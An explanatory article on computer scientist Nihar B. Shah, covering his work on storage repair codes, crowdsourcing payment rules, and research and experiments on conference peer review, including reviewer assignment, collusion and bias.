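# Nihar B. Shah: from coding theory and crowdsourcing to research on peer review

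## Who is Nihar Shah, and what did he work on before peer review?

Nihar B. Shah is a computer scientist and associate professor in the Machine Learning and Computer Science Departments at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He studies how groups of people evaluate more items than any one person could look at. In *Nihar Shah*, a short biography on the website of the publishers' association STM, he calls these "distributed human evaluations", in which each person judges a few items and each item has only a few judges. University admissions and much hiring work this way, but most of his research at Carnegie Mellon has been on peer review, in which scientists assess one another's papers before publication.

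Computer scientists usually publish mainly at conferences, which run peer review on a fixed calendar. Authors submit their papers by a deadline, and the organisers reject those that break rules on, say, length or anonymity (a desk rejection, which involves no decision on scientific merit). Volunteer reviewers then bid, which means saying which submissions they would like to review and which they would not. Software combines the bids with a comparison between each submission and each reviewer's past papers to produce a similarity score, which estimates how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper. An assignment program then typically looks for the highest total similarity it can reach while giving every paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers. The reviewers write reviews and give scores, the authors usually get a chance to reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper among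 themselves. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, recommends a decision, and the programme chairs accept or reject the paper. All this takes a few months, at a scale that few journals face. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, about double the year before, and had a committee of 28,000 people to handle them.

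Shah trained as an electronics engineer. He spent his first years in research on the mathematics of hard-disk failure, then wrote a doctoral thesis on how to get good data from anonymous workers on the internet.

### Career and honours

| Dates | Place | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| By 2007 | National Institute of Technology Karnataka, Surathkal | Bachelor's degree in electronics and communication |
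| July 2007 to July 2008 | Adobe Systems, Bangalore | Engineer on Captivate, a program for making online courses |
| 2010 | Indian Institute of Science, Bangalore | Master's degree in telecommunication, under P. Vijay Kumar |
| July 2010 to June 2011 | Indian Institute of Science and Infosys | Project associate, on networks that distribute media files |
| 2011 to 2017 | University of California, Berkeley | PhD in electrical engineering and computer sciences, under Martin Wainwright and Kannan Ramchandran |
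| Summers of 2013 and 2014 | Microsoft Research, Redmond | Intern, on crowdsourcing algorithms |
| From 2017 | Carnegie Mellon University | Assistant professor, later associate professor |

Shah was still an assistant professor in March 2020, when Young (2020) reported on his grant in *Shah Earns NSF CAREER Award*. He had become an associate professor by 30 October 2024, when the Indian Institute of Science (IISc, 2024) announced a medal for him.

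A Microsoft Research fellowship supported Shah's doctoral work from 2014 to 2016. His thesis won Berkeley's David J. Sakrison Memorial Prize, which, as Young reports, goes to a "truly outstanding piece of research". In 2020 he received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's most prestigious award for young faculty. It provided $648,000 over five years to design algorithms that reduce bias and dishonest behaviour in peer review, with open-source tools for the people who run it. In 2024 IISc gave him its Young Alumnus Medal, awarded that year for the first time, to two graduates under 40. The citation praises his work on the foundations of distributed human evaluation and lists peer review, hiring, healthcare and judicial processes as applications.

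In 2026 he received the Allen Newell Award for Research Excellence from Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. The school gives the award for work that epitomises the view of Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, that "good science responds to real phenomena or real problems", according to *Dhulipala Honored with Allen Newell Award for Research Excellence* (2023), a notice about an earlier winner from UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland. Shah has also worked within the peer review system he studies, as co-editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* since 2025 and as scientific integrity chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and 2026.

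### Rebuilding a lost disk

Shah's master's thesis was titled *Minimizing Repair Bandwidth in Distributed Storage Systems*. He wrote most of the related papers with K. V. Rashmi, a fellow student in Bangalore who also went on to Berkeley. They usually marked themselves as equal contributors.

A data centre spreads each file over many machines because, among thousands of machines, some are always failing. The simplest protection is to keep three full copies, which triples the storage needed. An erasure code protects the file with less storage. A Reed–Solomon code, the classic kind, can turn ten blocks of data into fourteen, any ten of which are enough to recover the file. The file then survives the loss of any four machines and takes up only 1.4 times its original size.

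When a single machine fails, which is the usual case, the Reed–Solomon code requires the replacement machine to fetch ten blocks to rebuild one, whereas with plain copies it reads the missing block from another copy. Rashmi, Shah and colleagues measured the effect on a Facebook warehouse cluster in a 2013 paper and found that recovery moved more than a hundred terabytes a day across the network.

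A regenerating code is an erasure code that keeps this repair traffic low. Alexandros Dimakis and colleagues, among them both of Shah's later Berkeley advisers, introduced the idea in 2007. The set-up has *n* machines, or nodes, each of which stores α symbols. Any *k* nodes must be able to recover the whole file of *B* symbols. When a node fails, its replacement contacts *d* of the survivors and downloads β symbols from each, so a repair costs *d*β symbols of traffic. Dimakis and colleagues proved a limit on how large the file can be:

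*B* ≤ min(α, *d*β) + min(α, (*d* − 1)β) + … + min(α, (*d* − *k* + 1)β)

Each of the *k* nodes that a reader visits contributes one term. In the worst case, each node is a replacement built with data from the nodes visited before it, so each successive node provides less new data.

The neatest code that Rashmi and Shah developed with Kumar and Ramchandran can be drawn as a pentagon with all its diagonals. The five corners are nodes, and the sides and diagonals make ten edges, one between every pair of nodes. Each edge holds one symbol; nine of the symbols are data, and the tenth, the parity symbol, is their sum. Each node stores the symbols on the four edges that meet at it, so each symbol is stored in exactly two nodes.

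Suppose a reader can reach only nodes 1, 2 and 3. Only the edge between nodes 4 and 5 touches none of them, so the reader has nine of the ten symbols and can work out the last from the sum. Any other three nodes also work, since they always miss exactly one edge.

Suppose node 5 fails. Nodes 1 to 4 each still have the symbol on the edge they shared with it. Each sends that symbol to the replacement node, which then has everything node 5 stored. This takes four symbols, whereas recovering the whole file first would take nine. The group named the method repair-by-transfer because the machines only transfer data and don't have to calculate anything. In the formula, *k* = 3, *d* = 4, α = 4 and β = 1 give 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so no code with these settings can hold a larger file.

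The saving requires more disk space. The pentagon stores four symbols per node, while a Reed–Solomon code that recovers the same nine symbols from any three of five nodes stores three. The formula also allows an intermediate option that stores three symbols per node and transfers six per repair. The better choice depends on whether disk space or network capacity is scarcer in a given data centre.

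Repair-by-transfer also has the drawback that every surviving node must take part in the repair. In a 2011 paper, Rashmi, Shah and Kumar removed this requirement with a product-matrix construction. They arrange the file in a symmetric matrix *M*, give each node *i* its own vector ψ*ᵢ*, and have the node store the product of ψ*ᵢ* and *M*. When node *f* fails, each helper multiplies what it holds by ψ*_f* and sends the resulting number. Any *d* such numbers determine *M* times ψ*_f*, which gives the symbols the lost node held because *M* is symmetric. The construction achieves the lowest possible repair traffic for every choice of *n*, *k* and *d*, and a variant achieves the lowest possible storage for many of them. The paper won best-paper awards in data storage from the engineers' society IEEE. In a 2012 paper, the group showed that codes that restore a lost node exactly can achieve almost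 none of the compromises between those two extremes that the formula seems to permit.

Operators of large clusters were unlikely to replace Reed–Solomon codes outright, and the later work at Berkeley took that as given. Rashmi, Shah and Ramchandran devised "piggybacking", which leaves the existing code in place and hides a little extra information in it. A small case shows the trick. Two files, with symbols a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂, sit on four nodes:

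| Node | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | b₁ |
| 2 | a₂ | b₂ |
| 3 | a₁ + a₂ | b₁ + b₂ |
| 4 | a₁ + 2a₂ | b₁ + 2b₂ + a₁ |

The a₁ at the end of the last row is the piggyback. If node 1 fails, its replacement ordinarily downloads four symbols, two for each file. With the piggyback, it downloads only three, the second-file symbols of nodes 2, 3 and 4. The first two give b₁, and subtracting b₁ and 2b₂ from the third leaves a₁. The nodes store no more than before.

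In 2014, Rashmi, Shah and colleagues at Berkeley and Facebook described Hitchhiker, a system that applies this idea. They built it into the Hadoop file system and tested it on a production data-warehouse cluster at Facebook. It cut network traffic and disk reads during reconstruction by 35% and the time to read the data by 32%, with the same storage and fault tolerance as the underlying Reed–Solomon code.

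### Comparing without a formula

By 2013 Shah was working on crowdsourcing as well as data storage. Crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk let researchers pay strangers a few cents each to label photographs or judge search results. The answers are plentiful but often wrong. In his Berkeley thesis, *Learning From People*, Shah divides the problem into how to estimate the truth from such answers "under minimal modeling assumptions" and how to pay people so that they give better answers.

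The first half deals mostly with pairwise comparisons. Asking someone whether essay A is better than essay B avoids the problem that one person's 6 is another person's 8 on a numerical scale. (Shah and colleagues had argued in 2013 for using such comparisons in online courses where students grade one another.) The comparisons are noisy, though, so the natural quantity to estimate for each pair is the probability that a person would prefer A to B.

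The usual models are parametric, meaning that a fixed formula determines all these probabilities from a few numbers. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, every item has a hidden quality *w*, and A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*w*_A − *w*_B)). For a hundred items, 99 numbers determine the probabilities for all 4,950 pairs. This keeps the model simple but requires strong assumptions. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, the odds multiply, so under the model A must beat C exactly 80% of the time. Under the Thurstone model, which uses a bell curve instead of this formula, the figure is about 81%. If people actually prefer A to C 95% of the time, neither model can fit all three pairs, however much data the researcher collects.

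A permutation-based model drops the formula and keeps only an order. It assumes that the items have a true ranking, which is a permutation of the list, and that if A ranks above B, then A does at least as well as B against every other item. In the example, this means only that A beats C at least two times in three. Both older models are special cases of this one. The new model can still be wrong, because it rules out rock-paper-scissors cycles and lower-ranked items that happen to be very good against one particular rival.

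Shah, Sivaraman Balakrishnan, Adityanand Guntuboyina and Wainwright showed in a 2017 paper that the permutation-based model's looser assumptions reduce accuracy very little, although estimating more unknowns from the same data normally makes estimates less accurate. If people compare each pair of *n* items about once, the best achievable average squared error in the probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, up to logarithmic factors, under both the permutation-based model and the parametric ones. Shah calls this "a surprising win-win", though it applies only to statistical accuracy. The estimator that reaches the 1/*n* rate has no obvious fast algorithm over the whole class of models, and the error of the simple method that the four researchers analysed as a substitute shrinks only like 1/√*n*.

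The results are better for someone who only wants a ranking. Shah and Wainwright analysed a very simple method, which counts how many comparisons each item has won and sorts the items by that count. They proved that it finds the top items with as few comparisons as any method could need, up to a constant factor. Their proof makes no assumption about the form of the win probabilities.

The same idea applies to labelling. The standard model, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, assumes that each worker has the same chance of being right on every question. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright assumed instead that workers can be ranked by ability and questions by difficulty. In their model, a better worker is at least as likely as a worse one to get any given question right, and each worker is at least as likely to get an easier question right as a harder one.

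### Double or nothing

The second half of the thesis is about paying workers, and grew out of work with Dengyong Zhou of Microsoft Research. A worker who earns the same for every answer has good reason to guess when unsure, and guesses make the data less reliable. Shah and Zhou asked what payment rule would make it in workers' interest to skip the questions they could not answer.

In their set-up, the employer mixes in a few "gold-standard" questions whose answers it already knows, and pays each worker according to their results on those. Workers cannot tell which questions these are. The employer picks a threshold, say 50%, and wants workers to answer when their confidence is above it and skip when it is below. Shah and Zhou add a "no-free-lunch" condition, under which a worker who attempts some of the gold-standard questions and gets all the attempted ones wrong receives nothing.

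Their rule begins with a small base payment. At a threshold of 50%, each right answer to a gold-standard question doubles the payment, each skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. Suppose a worker has 24 cents and one question left. Skipping keeps the 24 cents. Answering with 60% confidence is worth 0.6 × 48 = 28.8 cents on average, so the worker should answer. With 40% confidence it is worth 0.4 × 48 = 19.2 cents, so the worker should skip. At 50% the two options are equal, whatever the payment was before, because the rule multiplies it. For a threshold of 80%, the employer multiplies by 1/0.8 = 1.25 instead of 2.

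Rules that add and subtract can also put the dividing line at 50%. With three gold-standard questions and a top payment of 96 cents, double-or-nothing starts from 12 cents. An additive rule could start from 48 cents, add 16 for each right answer and subtract 16 for each wrong one.

| Result on the three questions | Double-or-nothing | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three right | 96 cents | 96 cents |
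| Two right, one skipped | 48 cents | 80 cents |
| Two right, one wrong | 0 | 64 cents |
| Three skipped | 12 cents | 48 cents |
| One wrong, two skipped | 0 | 32 cents |
| Random clicks, four options each (average) | 1.5 cents | 24 cents |

The additive rule pays 32 cents to someone whose only answer was wrong, which is the free lunch. It also pays a quarter of the top payment to someone who clicks at random.

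Shah and Zhou proved that theirs is the only rule that rewards honest skipping at the chosen threshold and also meets the no-free-lunch condition. Suppose a worker gets the first of two gold-standard questions wrong. If the worker skips the second, the no-free-lunch condition sets the payment at zero. A worker whose confidence in the second answer is exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between skipping and answering. Since the rule must work for every level of confidence in the first answer, this indifference must hold even when the first answer is wrong. Answering the second question must therefore also pay nothing, even if that answer is right. The same reasoning extends to longer lists of questions.

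No-free-lunch is, as Shah describes it, "mild and natural" on its own, but combined with the demand for honesty it produces a rule that pays nothing to a careful worker who gets two answers right and one wrong. The 50% threshold also holds only for workers who care about average earnings. Workers who dislike risk will skip more questions. If a worker's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, they will answer only when more than about 71% sure. In Shah and Zhou's preliminary experiments on real workers, with over 900 worker-task pairs, the rule led to significantly lower error rates while spending stayed the same or fell.

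Shah and Zhou derived similar multiplicative rules for tasks in which workers state how confident they are, can select every option that could be right, or can correct their own answer after seeing someone else's.

All of these rules require known correct answers to at least a few questions, but many judgments, such as ratings of restaurants or research papers, have no correct answer that anyone can look up. For such judgments, Vijay Kamble, Shah and others developed a rule that pays people for agreeing with one another, and pays more when the answer they agree on is uncommon.

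## How did he come to study peer review, and what methods did his group build?

Peer review has most of the features that make crowdsourcing difficult. In both, some judges know the subject much better than others, and judges use the rating scale differently. Shah lists fraud, subjectivity and miscalibration (differences in how people use a scale) among the problems that reviewing shares with admissions and hiring. In the abstract of his talk *Battling Unfair Demons in Peer Review*, he adds noise and strategic behaviour. His thesis had already dealt with noisy answers, workers who use rating scales differently and workers who guess for money.

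He describes the problems in these places but doesn't say how he came to them, so the link between the two subjects is an inference from his work. His 2013 argument for comparisons in online courses was probably one step from the first subject to the second, because students who grade one another are doing a kind of peer review.

Only some of the tools carry over to peer review. A conference can't mix in gold-standard papers, because it has no stock of papers of agreed merit. Reviewers are volunteers, so organisers can't pay them by results. Many have also submitted papers to the same conference, so they have a stake in the outcome that someone labelling photographs doesn't have.

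### The NIPS 2016 reviews

Shah's publications on peer review begin with a study of the 2016 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. Isabelle Guyon and Ulrike von Luxburg ran the review process as programme chairs, and Shah, Behzad Tabibian and Krikamol Muandet did most of the data analysis afterwards. The five published the results in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017), which covers 2,425 papers and the 13,674 reviews that 3,242 reviewers wrote of them.

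Most papers were supposed to get six reviewers, but 816 papers received five or fewer positive bids, and 278 of those received two or fewer. Half of the reviewers made 90% of the positive bids, while 1,201 people bid positively on at most two papers, even though most reviewers had to take at least three. For many papers, the assignment program therefore had to rely mostly on subject areas and text similarity.

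Reviewers rated each paper from 1 to 5 on quality, novelty, impact and clarity. The chairs had asked them to give a 3 or better only to papers in the top 30% of submissions, but nearly 60% of the scores were 3 or better. Shah and colleagues suggest that either the submissions were unusually strong that year or the reviewers were poorly calibrated. The first explanation works only if reviewers were comparing papers with those from earlier years, because 60% of one year's papers can't be in that year's top 30%. The conference accepted only 568 papers, so many authors received good scores and then a rejection.

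Whole-number scores also produced many ties. On each of the four criteria, reviewers gave the same score to both papers in more than 30% of the pairs they reviewed. Ties were even more common among the accepted papers and the best of the rejected ones, where area chairs most need to tell papers apart.

This was a chance to try the comparisons Shah had studied in his thesis. After the reviews were in, but before the decisions went out, the organisers asked reviewers to rank the papers they had read, and 2,189 did. The rankings played no part in the decisions. They broke the ties, and they agreed with the order of the same reviewer's median scores in about 90% of cases. But two reviewers who had read the same two papers disagreed about as often in their rankings as in their scores.

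Rankings also helped catch mistakes. In 55 cases, a reviewer had scored one paper above another on all four criteria but ranked it lower. In 349 cases, a reviewer had marked a paper as fatally flawed but ranked it above one without such a flaw. Shah and colleagues suggest that conferences check for such contradictions automatically and ask the reviewer to explain them.

Authors' rebuttals seemed to change little. Authors submitted rebuttals for 2,188 papers, but reviewers changed only 1,193 of the 12,154 reviews already submitted, and the average score moved by less than 0.1. The researchers had no earlier copies of the written comments, so they could not tell whether reviewers had revised their comments without changing their scores. Final decisions tended to match the opinions of reviewers who joined the discussion, but that doesn't establish that the discussion changed anyone's mind.

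The whole study has the same weakness because the researchers used existing records, had no comparison group, and looked at scores and rankings but not the text of the reviews. Without a true ranking of the 2,425 papers, they could measure how much reviewers disagreed but not how often the conference's decisions were wrong.

### Helping the worst-served paper

A conference that maximises total similarity can leave one paper with hopeless reviewers. Suppose that two papers need one reviewer each, each reviewer takes one paper, and the similarity scores are these:

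| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Assigning paper A to reviewer 1 and paper B to reviewer 2 gives a total of 0.9, while the opposite assignment gives 0.8. The usual program maximises the total, so it picks the first assignment, even though reviewer 2 knows nothing about paper B. *PeerReview4All* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2018) instead maximises the fit of the worst-served paper. It therefore picks the second assignment, in which the lowest score is 0.3 rather than 0.

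Ari Kobren and colleagues found this problem at a large computer vision conference. In both 2017 and 2018, maximising total similarity would have given at least one paper only reviewers with a similarity of zero, even though other assignments could have given every paper tolerable reviewers. Unusual and interdisciplinary work is the most likely to get poor matches, because few reviewers suit it well and those reviewers are also needed for other papers.

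Finding the fairest assignment exactly is NP-hard, so Ivan Stelmakh, Shah and Aarti Singh, all at Carnegie Mellon, built an algorithm that approximates it. If each paper needs three reviewers, the algorithm adds reviewer–paper pairs one at a time, best match first, until there are enough to give every paper one reviewer. It fills the other two places in a similar way. It then builds a second assignment by looking first for two well-matched reviewers per paper, and a third by looking first for three. It keeps the assignment whose worst-served paper has the best-matched reviewers, makes that paper's reviewers final, and repeats the process for the remaining papers.

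With three reviewers per paper, the worst-served paper is guaranteed at least a third of the best fit that any method could give it. This guarantee holds for a conference of any size, though it sounds weak. Stelmakh and colleagues also proved that, under their statistical models of reviewing, the method is close to the best possible accuracy in identifying the top papers. They went back to Mechanical Turk for an experiment with real people, where they could measure accuracy objectively.

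The method takes the similarity scores as given, so it can't help a paper whose scores are wrong. Newer AI may not fix wrong scores, since *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (2026) reports that older ways of comparing texts did better. The method also doesn't protect against reviewers who distort the scores on purpose.

### Assignment by lottery

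Some reviewers try to manipulate which papers they are assigned. Investigators at a few computer science conferences have uncovered collusion rings, groups of authors and reviewers who arrange to review one another's papers favourably. Other reviewers seek out a paper to get it rejected. If the assignment program always maximizes the total score, a reviewer who can raise their score for a paper can often secure it.

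Steven Jecmen, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, worked on a remedy with Shah, Fei Fang, Ryan Liu, and Hanrui Zhang and Vincent Conitzer of Duke University. In their 2020 paper, *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, the organisers choose a cap *q* on the probability that any reviewer is assigned any particular paper. The method does not try to identify who is lying. Jecmen has since led several more papers with Shah and Fang on the manipulation of assignments.

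Write *S*(*r*, *p*) for the similarity between reviewer *r* and paper *p*, and *F*(*r*, *p*) for the probability that *r* gets *p*. The program chooses the probabilities to

maximise Σ *S*(*r*, *p*) × *F*(*r*, *p*), summed over all reviewers and papers,

subject to:

- Σ*ᵣ* *F*(*r*, *p*) = ℓ for every paper *p*, so that each paper gets ℓ reviewers;
- Σ*ₚ* *F*(*r*, *p*) ≤ *k* for every reviewer *r*, so that nobody gets more than *k* papers;
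- 0 ≤ *F*(*r*, *p*) ≤ *q* for every pair.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Setting *q* = 1 gives the ordinary assignment. Organisers can also set a separate cap for each pair, such as a lower one when the reviewer and author have worked together.

Take two papers that need one reviewer each, and three reviewers who can take at most one paper:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
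|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reviewer 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Reviewer 3 has a deal with paper A's author and has raised their score for A from an honest 0.5 to 1.0. Without a cap, reviewer 3 is certain to get A, reviewer 2 gets B, and the total is 1.8. With a cap of 0.5, the program does best by splitting A evenly between reviewers 3 and 1, and B evenly between reviewers 2 and 1. The expected total is then 0.5 × (1.0 + 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 1.6, which is 11% less.

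The conference still has to turn these probabilities into an assignment. Tossing a separate coin for each paper would give reviewer 1 both papers a quarter of the time, which breaks the rules. The conference can instead toss one coin for both papers. On heads, reviewer 3 gets A and reviewer 1 gets B; on tails, reviewer 1 gets A and reviewer 2 gets B. Jecmen and colleagues give a procedure for drawing such an assignment at a conference of any size.

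The cap can lower the total similarity score even when everyone is honest. If reviewer 3 had left the score at 0.5, the ordinary total would have been 1.6 and the cap would have cut it to 1.4. On similarity scores reconstructed from a 2018 machine learning conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a cap of 0.5 kept 90.8% of the best possible total. The researchers could also keep close associates, such as colleagues at one institution, from reviewing the same paper together, because two dishonest reviewers out of three can outvote the honest one. In a test with random groups of 15 reviewers, this extra rule did not lower the total any further.

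At a cap of 0.5, though, a colluder can still get the paper half the time, and the lottery doesn't prevent a dishonest review after that. The basic cap also applies to each reviewer separately, so an author with several friends among the reviewers has a better chance of getting one of them than an author with only one friend. Nobody knows how much cheating the method prevents at a real conference, because the organisers don't know who was trying to cheat.

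OpenReview, a non-profit platform that handles reviewing for most of the top AI conferences, has offered the lottery since 2021. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used the lottery in 2022 and 2023. Shah is on OpenReview's board.

### Judging assignments that never happened

Similarity only predicts how good a review will be, so a 9% loss in similarity may mean a smaller or larger loss in review quality. The lottery turned out to offer a way to check, because its results could be used to estimate how other assignment rules would have performed. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, without asking for extra reviews.

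They knew the probability that the lottery had given to each pairing of reviewer and paper, and they could calculate the probability under any other rule. If the lottery gave a pairing a 25% chance and the other rule would have given it 50%, they counted that review twice. For *N* reviews, the estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *Y* × *P*(new rule) / *P*(lottery),

where *Y* is a measure of the review's quality, here mainly the reviewer's own rating of their expertise on the paper.

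The calculation doesn't work for pairings that the lottery could never have produced. For those, Saveski and colleagues calculated a range, first by filling in the lowest and highest possible ratings. That range was often too wide to be useful, so they narrowed it by assuming either that similar pairings lead to similar ratings or that a better match on every count never leads to a lower rating. The second assumption is rough. It held for a little under 80% of the pairs of reviews where they could check it.

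They had data from a 2021 workshop on privacy, with 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a cap of 0.5, and from one stage of AAAI 2022, with 8,450 papers, 3,145 reviewers and a cap of 0.52. The workshop had weighted bids and text similarity equally. Raising the weight on text to between 0.75 and 0.9 would have assigned reviewers who rated their own expertise significantly higher. At AAAI, where text already had a weight of 0.75 relative to subject areas, low weights appeared to do worse, but it was unclear whether higher ones would help. The evidence for weighting text more heavily than bids therefore comes mostly from one small workshop.

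The workshop data showed no sign that the lottery significantly reduced expertise, and at AAAI looser caps would have raised expertise only slightly. This is good news for organisers who want to use a cap, though people who call themselves experts don't always write good reviews.

### Collusion rings and stolen identities

The lottery limits the damage from collusion but does not identify the colluders. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) later asked whether organisers could find a ring from the bids and author lists alone. They planted artificial rings in two sets of bidding data, one from a real conference and one partly synthetic, and ran established fraud-detection algorithms on both.

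The algorithms did badly. When ten colluders all bid on one another's papers, the best algorithm named a group that overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either, so an algorithm that names ten people, five of them correctly, scores 33% against a ring of ten. The rings were artificial because nobody has a reliable record of how real colluders bid. Honest reviewers also form groups that bid heavily on one another's papers, so a conference that acted on an algorithm's results could ruin the reputations of innocent people. Jecmen and colleagues conclude that detection will need more complex methods and other data, such as text similarity and publication records.

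Organisers also have to know who their reviewers are. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes investigations by OpenReview's staff at several AI conferences in early 2024 and April 2025. The staff found 94 fake reviewer profiles, which researchers had created under other researchers' names to give their own papers favourable reviews. All 94 had passed a check that the user controlled the email address. The figure counts only the cases that the staff caught, so it does not show how common the fraud is.

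Shah and colleagues recommend that platforms tie each reviewer to the account that submitted their earlier papers, and that established researchers vouch for newcomers and face consequences if they vouch falsely. They also want universities to keep a closer watch on the email addresses they issue. OpenReview has already adopted several of their recommendations. But conferences must vet thousands of reviewers within days, and no internationally recognised proof of identity is practical online at that scale. Random assignment lowers a fake reviewer's chance of being assigned the paper they are targeting, but the four researchers write that "stronger solutions are needed". Even a perfect identity check would not stop two real reviewers from making a private deal.

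## What did the experiments inside conferences find?

The NIPS 2016 records could not show whether a different rule would have led to different decisions. Finding that out takes a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people or papers to conditions by chance, so that only the condition or luck can explain a later difference. Such trials are hard to run because, according to *The present and future of peer review*, journals must agree to treat submissions differently at random, and people who know they are in an experiment may not behave as usual. A big conference is a good place to try, because thousands of reviewers do the same job in the same few weeks with real decisions at stake, but the researchers need the organisers' support.

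Shah's group had that access in 2020, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Ivan Stelmakh, the workflow chair, supported the work of some 3,000 reviewers. He was a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon from 2017 to 2022, advised by Shah and Aarti Singh, and his thesis was *Making Scientific Peer Review Scientific*. Singh and Hal Daumé III, of the University of Maryland and Microsoft Research, were the programme chairs, and Shah, who was also Stelmakh's co-author, was an area chair. In *Towards Fair, Equitable, and Efficient Peer Review*, Stelmakh (2021) describes designing and running several experiments with the ICML programme committee.

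### Who speaks first

Some area chairs open a paper's discussion by asking the most negative reviewer to speak first, and others ask the most positive. If reviewers tend to follow whoever speaks first, which psychologists call herding, whether a paper is accepted depends partly on its area chair's habits.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this on 1,544 ICML papers with middling scores and some disagreement between reviewers. The team asked both the most positive and the most negative reviewer of every paper to contribute to the discussion, and randomized only the order. Asking a reviewer to start also makes them more likely to take part at all. If the team had asked only the positive reviewer on half the papers and only the negative one on the other half, the first half would have had more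 positive reviewers in the discussion even without herding. The team didn't tell reviewers about the experiment. Shah, Singh and Daumé did not know which papers were in it, and the analysis left out the papers that Shah handled.

The requests worked, with the most positive reviewer opening 53% of the discussions in the positive-first group and 9% in the negative-first group. Both kinds of reviewer took part about equally often in each group. The conference accepted 21% of the positive-first papers and 25% of the negative-first papers. Herding would have produced a gap in the other direction. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 8 percentage points lower for the positive-first group to 1 point higher.

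If herding occurs in these discussions, asking a paper's most positive reviewer to speak first raises its chance of acceptance by at most about one percentage point. The requests changed who spoke first for only about 44% of papers, so the limit for those papers is closer to two points. Average scores barely changed in either group.

The main threat to this result is the choice of papers. If most of them had an obvious outcome, no opening comment could have mattered. Area chairs later classed only 30% of them as borderline. Stelmakh and colleagues reply that the figure was 18% for the other submissions, and that the area chairs classified papers after the discussion had settled some doubts. They also compared only discussions started by the two most extreme reviewers, so a reviewer with a middling score might have a different effect.

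### Students as reviewers

ICML also needed more reviewers. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* describes how Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues looked for them among master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly at five leading US universities. They set up a practice conference with 19 unpublished papers and asked each volunteer to review one. Of the 187 people who received a paper, 134 sent in a review. The team judged the reviews with help from an outside expert and the papers' authors, and invited the 52 best volunteers to review for ICML. Only 12% of them would have met the conference's usual requirements for volunteer reviewers.

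At ICML each recruit reviewed three papers, serving as an extra fourth reviewer on each. A senior researcher answered their questions, and the organisers sent them examples and pointed out common faults, such as reviews that discussed the authors instead of the paper. The mentoring took about half as much work as an area chair's job.

| | 52 recruits | 3,012 regular reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive bids per reviewer | 34.6 | 27.4 |
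| Reviewers with at least one review in by the deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Average review length, in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Reviews whose writer joined the discussion | 68% | 58% |
| Reviews revised after the authors' reply | 61% | 43% |
| Area chairs' average rating of a review, from 1 to 3 | 2.26 | 2.08 |

Area chairs did not know which reviewers were recruits. The 0.18-point gap in their ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the comparison was not randomized. The recruits had fewer papers and were better matched to them. They had bid positively on 99% of their assigned papers, against 88% for regular reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues accept that the better match confounds the comparison, though they think it came partly from the recruits' more active bidding. They regard the lighter load as part of the treatment, since they wanted to know whether novices could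 do well with special care. The recruits also did better than 305 regular reviewers from the same universities.

A harder problem is that the recruits' reviews were two-thirds longer, and busy area chairs may have mistaken length for quality. Alexander Goldberg, Shah and colleagues tested for that kind of mistake at NeurIPS 2022 in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023). They padded real reviews with text that added no information, then randomly gave volunteers either the original or the padded version to rate. The padded versions got higher ratings. The trial didn't need an objective measure of review quality, which nobody has, because the padding was useless by design. The volunteers may not be typical of area chairs, but part of the recruits' lead in the ratings may still be due to length.

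### Papers with a rejection behind them

The practice conference had a second purpose, which the students did not know about. Several conferences had begun asking authors to declare earlier rejections so that reviewers could see what had changed, and authors feared that reviewers would hold the rejection against them. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) put a short checklist on the first page of each paper. For a random half of the reviewers, it included a line stating that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper, whether or not this was true.

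The researchers dropped one reviewer who had misread the instructions, which left 133, 65 of whom had seen the line. Those 65 scored the same papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the others (95% confidence interval: 0.24 to 1.30 points lower). Their marks for quality fell most, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own judgment didn't change.

A drop of that size can matter when many papers score close to the acceptance threshold. At ICML 2012, papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers with 2.33. With three reviewers, that gap is one point from one person. The higher-scoring papers probably had other strengths too, so the gap in scores doesn't explain the whole difference in acceptance.

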